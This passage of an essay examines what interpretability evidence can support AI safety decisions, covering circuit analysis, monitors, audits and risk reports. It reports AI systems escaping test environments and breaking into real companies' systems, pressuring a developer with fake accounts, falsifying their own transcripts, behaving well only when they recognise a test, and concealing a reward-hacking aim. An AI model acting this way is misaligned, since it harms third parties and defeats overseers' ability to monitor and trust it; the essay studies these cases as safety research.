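Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that removing selected neurons can have a larger effect than removing random ones without revealing what information the selected neurons carry. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

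### Different circuits, same computation

Different circuits can amount to the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict D. The researchers used rare words to find some circuits and common words to find others, and the circuits differed with word frequency. In the largest model, even the circuits from three searches with equally common words shared only 21% to 27% of their connections.

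The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found only for one group of words helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own. To check that this test could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or using a memorised table. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. In these networks, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the copying circuits differed mainly because the search selected from interchangeable connections.

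Mahale argues that this does not explain the GPT-2 results, because those circuits were right about different examples. Their agreement score was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This overall score is weak evidence, because circuits close to guessing would score low whatever GPT-2 does internally. But the score stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes with about 95% accuracy. That is stronger evidence, though such accurate circuits make few errors to compare.

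The network itself could also be redundant. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible. For the task with two names, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, which shared only 96. Each circuit gave the right answer every time on its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that several partly redundant mechanisms are active at once in normal use. If so, an analyst's explanation that includes only one of them is incomplete rather than false.

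Their own results give some reason for doubt. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained, so the second circuit was not an independent backup. With so many possible combinations of connections, a search may also find some that perform the task in isolation but that the full model does not use in that way.

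### When several explanations are good enough

In their study of tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply works when all the candidate explanations agree about what the user wants to know. The three readings of the logic circuit agree about every ordinary output, so any of them will do for someone who only needs those outputs. As with the two skull networks, the difference matters to a developer who wants to edit or monitor the network's internals. Choosing the simplest explanation is not reliable either, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

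The most useful tests are interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results, such as overwriting the left neuron in layer 2. To find out whether a network has two independent routes to the same behaviour, an analyst can remove each circuit separately and then both together. If it does, the behaviour should survive the removal of either circuit alone but not of both. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only removing several circuits in this way could confirm that the redundancy is in the model itself, and they have not run that test.

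If the circuits came from different kinds of input, the analyst should also run each circuit on the others' inputs, keeping only that circuit's connections. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which lets information bypass the circuit. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of one set of connections by up to 85 percentage points. Repeating the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select reduces noise, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between two explanations that both recur.

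In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared whole families of networks instead of single circuits. They varied the parts of each model that do not matter for the task and checked whether the internal values of the two resulting families could be told apart. They tested networks built to recognise whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

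The method can show that two models probably share an algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva had no built-in answer to compare with for GPT-2 and another family of language models. They relied on circuits that earlier researchers had found, both to decide which parts to vary and to check the result. Errors in those circuits could therefore affect both steps.

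## Evidence needed before a safety decision rests on an explanation

Safety researchers use explanations for four purposes, which demand increasingly strong evidence: raising an alarm, diagnosing a known failure, predicting behaviour in new conditions, and ruling out a hidden dangerous process. A mistake in an explanation wastes a few minutes if the explanation only prompts a loan officer to recheck an application, but it can harm thousands of customers if a bank lets its model decide unsupervised because an analysis found no hidden fault.

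| Evidence | Alarm | Diagnosis | Prediction | Ruling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on randomised or sound models | Needed | Needed | Useful | Needed |
| A claim that could turn out to be false | Useful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Interventions on realistic inputs | Useful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Interventions on internal values | Useful | Needed for claims about the process | Useful | Needed |
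| Agreement between analysts | Useful | Needed | Useful | Needed |
| Predictions fixed in advance on new cases | Useful | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Recovery of planted faults | Useful | Useful | Useful | Needed |
| An account of how much the analysis covers | Useful | Useful | Useful | Needed |

### Raising an alarm

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, because someone checks each flagged case before acting on it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a bank's applications goes badly wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 applications, it catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and flags 999 sound ones. Only about 7% of its alarms are correct, but the bank has to check 1,079 applications instead of 100,000.

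Anthropic used a crude first stage of this kind to look for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

A saliency map that highlights a hospital tag can serve as an alarm if the developer then tests the network without the tag. Before relying on saliency maps for this, the developer needs to know how often they raise false alarms on ordinary cases. The maps should also respond to what the model has learned, which randomisation checks can test.

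### Diagnosing a known failure

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

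A diagnosis has to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If an analyst blames one sentence in the instructions, removing it should stop the unsanctioned actions. Those actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, so ten clean runs after the removal would be weak evidence. All ten would be clean about 10% of the time even if the sentence made no difference. It takes 13 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the true rate is lower than 21%.

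A company's diagnosis of an incident can determine what it changes. Anthropic's large scan concerned four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as resulting from the misconfigured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a statement it later walked back. Repairing the test is enough if the misconfiguration fully explains the incidents, but the model needs more training if its aims contributed.

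These explanations predict different behaviour. A model that broke into real systems only because it thought they were simulated should leave them alone once it knows they are real. The AISI runs are some evidence against misconfiguration as a general explanation, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. They are not conclusive, because the model may still have believed the people it reached were part of the exercise. An analyst could give the model clear evidence that those people were real, or change the activations that represent the situation as a simulation, and see whether its behaviour changes.

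Either test requires access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the investigation by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board, but could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The investigators could establish much of what the agents did, but without the model they could not test an explanation of why the agents did it.

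In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internals of models, gives an example of what such a diagnosis might have to settle. A model puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, and the developers have to find out whether it was confused or did so on purpose. He thinks nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. That account should also hold when a second analyst makes different choices. This is a demanding condition, since 73.2% of pairs of analyses in Mahale's GPT-2 study led to different statements.

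### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An explanation that fits the cases used to find it may fail on others. Before running new cases, the analyst should therefore write down what the explanation predicts for them and which results would count against it. Atrey and colleagues' template for claims about agents helps with this. Mahale went further and drafted two abstracts before the main experiment, one for each possible outcome, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise.

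The predictions also have to be more accurate than those someone could make without the explanation. Suppose an analyst uses an explanation to predict 90 of a bank's next 100 decisions correctly, and a simple rule based on past decisions gets 88 right. If their predictions differ on 12 applications, the analyst is right about seven of them and the rule about five, so the analyst does hardly better on these than a coin toss would. Searching for applications on which the predictions differ is a more efficient test, as long as the applications describe people who could exist.

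If an explanation's predictions hold in all the relevant conditions, the analyst doesn't need to know whether it describes the internal process correctly. Hoffman's weighted sums were good enough to predict a clinician's next judgement on a similar patient. Internal evidence becomes more important when the model will face new conditions that testers cannot reproduce.

### Models that recognise a test

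Tests can't easily reproduce ordinary use when a model can tell it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic discovered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

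The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between prompts that said it was in a test and prompts that said it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This is good evidence that the 0% depended partly on the model's awareness of the test. It does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in 8% of real conversations, because the tests present unusual temptations and the intervention only partially suppressed the awareness. Researchers also need to compare the 8% with the effect of a random change of the same size, as in the Sokoban experiments.

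A model's activations can also contain signs of test awareness that are absent from its text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises Anthropic's pre-release examination of Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The descriptions mentioned awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's text never expressed any suspicion.

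The tools also reported such awareness in about 4% of ordinary conversations used as a control, so a rate just over 5% in an evaluation is weak evidence by itself. But the rates changed in the expected direction when researchers made the tests more realistic or directly altered the model's awareness. These changes make it much less likely that the descriptions were just guesses.

Test awareness can make it impossible to tell from behaviour whether safety training has worked. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being evaluated. Either would produce good behaviour in tests. If training is responsible, the improvement should remain when researchers suppress that awareness; otherwise, at least part of it should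 disappear.

### Why it is easier to find a fault than to exclude one

One reproducible example is enough to prove that a model has a fault. To rule out a fault, an analyst needs to know that no input, tried or untried, would trigger it, and that no part of the network contains it in a form the method cannot read. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, can demonstrate misalignment "but failure to do so tells us little".

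How much a failed search tells depends on how often the method misses faults that are there. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults in models and counting how many the method finds. If it misses a fraction q of them, the chance that it finds all of 20 planted faults is

(1 − q)²⁰

For q = 0.139, this chance is 5%. So a method that finds 20 out of 20 may still miss up to about 14% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

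| Planted faults, all found | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the method finds only 19 of the 20, the limit rises to about 22%.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault of the planted kind. If the method misses 14% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to

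0.1 × 0.14 / (0.1 × 0.14 + 0.9) ≈ 1.5%

This reduction is useful and might be enough for a model that recommends films, but it would be a poor basis for giving a model control over a bank's security. If the method misses half of all natural faults because they are harder to find than planted ones, the chance falls only to about 5%.

Casper and colleagues noted that planted triggers are unusually strong, and there are other reasons to expect natural faults to be harder to find. Researchers plant only the faults they can think of, and 20 variations on one idea provide less evidence than 20 unrelated faults. Developers can also tune a method on planted faults until it finds them all, so the final count should use only faults they have never seen.

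A search can miss incidents by leaving out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a fourth because it excluded a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about coverage but is weaker evidence about detection, because finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of 53%, and Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it designed the scan.

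Several searches are better than one only if they miss different faults. If three searches each miss 30% of faults, together they miss 2.7% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same ones. A model that recognises when it is being tested could make every behavioural search fail. A search of the model's internals might still succeed, which is the best reason to add one.

The analyst also has to report how much of the model the internal search covers. Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders both leave a lot out. Even a tool that accounted for 99.9% of the variation in activations could miss a process that activates on one input in a million, because it adds almost nothing to the average. An explanation can likewise fit nearly all of a model's ordinary behaviour and omit the part that matters for safety.

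### Audits of models with planted aims

A language model with a hidden aim is a more realistic test than an image classifier with an emoji trigger. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even by exploiting the software's flaws, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

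The exercise shows that auditors can find such an aim, but it is weak evidence that internal tools work better than questioning the model. The successful teams could also search the training data, which described the flaws the model had learned to exploit. Only one team had less access, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

A result from 2026 removes one of these doubts. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, automated auditors equipped with natural language autoencoders identified an aim of the same kind without access to the training data. Opus 4.6 also had a fault that nobody had planted, in which it sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason. The autoencoders helped researchers trace this to malformed training data. The diagnosis was useful, though this kind of fault is easy to notice.

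A fair comparison would use many models with unrelated planted aims and some with none. One group of auditors would only question the models, while another would have the same amount of time but could also use tools for inspecting the models' internals. The organisers would count missed aims and false accusations for both groups. The models without planted aims are essential because an auditor who suspects every model will never miss one that has a planted aim, but will falsely accuse those that have none.

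Internal tools should have an advantage when a model does not report its aims accurately, and Zhou and colleagues found that models are often unreliable about what influenced their answers. But questioning a model takes little effort and sometimes works, so anyone proposing a tool that takes much more effort should have to show what it adds.

### The evidence behind a rating of "low"

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report rated this risk "very low".

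Anthropic's argument rests on claims including that the models probably have no strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they could use without being noticed, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The report supports the second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic also claims that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment remained. According to the report, one way the argument could fail is if the models are more aware of being tested than expected.

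METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk is probably low, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

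This conclusion should worry anyone who hopes explanations already justify trust in these models. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited requires no knowledge of what the model is trying to do, and it weakens as models become more capable. When it no longer holds, the company will need much better evidence about the models' aims, or safeguards that work even if those aims are bad.

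Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they need access to the model and its internals to rerun experiments or search for faults the company missed.

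In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact.

Reading what a model writes may become a less effective way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic increasingly needs to find the causes of incidents like those in the security tests. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate activations into text are making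 good progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The new priorities therefore match the evidence. Internal tools are good enough to raise alarms and help with diagnoses, but nobody has shown that they can rule out a hidden process. Even the alarms need more testing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail.

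### Practical tasks or a fuller understanding

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda argues that researchers should judge work on a model's internals by objective tasks that resemble what they eventually want to do, such as stopping a model from believing it is being tested. Without such tasks, researchers can very easily fool themselves, and even a true finding may be useless.

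His main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. His team spent the first half of 2024 raising these tools' scores for accurate and readable reconstructions of activations, and he doubts they learned much from it. The team then tried the tools on practical tasks. The tools were good for generating unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering (adding a fixed direction to the activations) worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

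The Sonnet 4.5 case also supports Nanda. Subtracting the difference between two sets of activations, one of the simplest internal interventions, exposed a serious problem with Anthropic's tests. According to Nanda, attempts at a near-complete understanding of the model contributed nothing to this finding. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, similarly complains that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action", and proposes systems that would let experts in other fields question a model and order specific corrections.

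Practical tasks cover only what researchers think to test. A probe for test awareness, for example, can succeed only because researchers thought of test awareness. A method could therefore do well on every task in use and still miss a hidden process that nobody has imagined. Critics of the practical approach also argue that it is nearly impossible to plan major scientific advances around their uses. Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of a theory of evolution.

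These critics want people to know that a safety method will work before they rely on it. Defenders of the practical approach reply that most progress comes from many limited improvements, which could prevent a disaster even if nobody can prove beforehand that they will. Both points are reasonable. Whether a laboratory can wait for fuller understanding depends on how soon it expects dangerous models, and judging by progress so far, the wait will probably be long.

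There is some evidence that a detailed account of a network can be used in ways a probe can't, since Taufeeque and colleagues used theirs to make a Sokoban agent solve a much larger puzzle. But that network was tiny compared with a language model, and their account of it was still incomplete.

The case for practical tasks is much stronger for alarms and diagnoses, because researchers can measure success directly. Ruling out a hidden process requires coverage, which the older programme was trying to achieve. However, Henry reports that Nanda doubts any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. If he is right, researchers lose little in the near term by giving up on full understanding, but they still have no method for the most demanding of the four uses.

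### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some explanation of high-risk systems, but not proof of how a model computes its output. Annex IV, which Mahale quotes from the amended text as consolidated in July 2026, lists what providers must include in their technical documentation. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that people need to interpret the system's outputs.

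Article 86(1) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

If these rules apply to a bank's loan model, the bank could describe the general logic by stating which entries the model receives, what it was trained to predict and how its score leads to a refusal. Under Article 86, it would have to tell a refused applicant whether a person reviewed the score and give the main grounds for the refusal. Attribution scores could help identify those grounds if they are faithful to the model's behaviour, but a list of the highest scores can leave out the entry most worth checking, as it did for the earlier applicant with the wrong utilisation figure.

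Mahale reads Annex IV more strictly, as a duty to describe how the system reaches its decisions, and treats circuits as the obvious evidence. The quoted words do not clearly require that much. But a company that chooses to include a claim about its model's internal process should be able to support it, and Mahale's results suggest this would be difficult. Even the least detailed explanation for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs of analyses. The more common version came from 72.9% of analyses, below the 80% that Mahale's most lenient rule requires.
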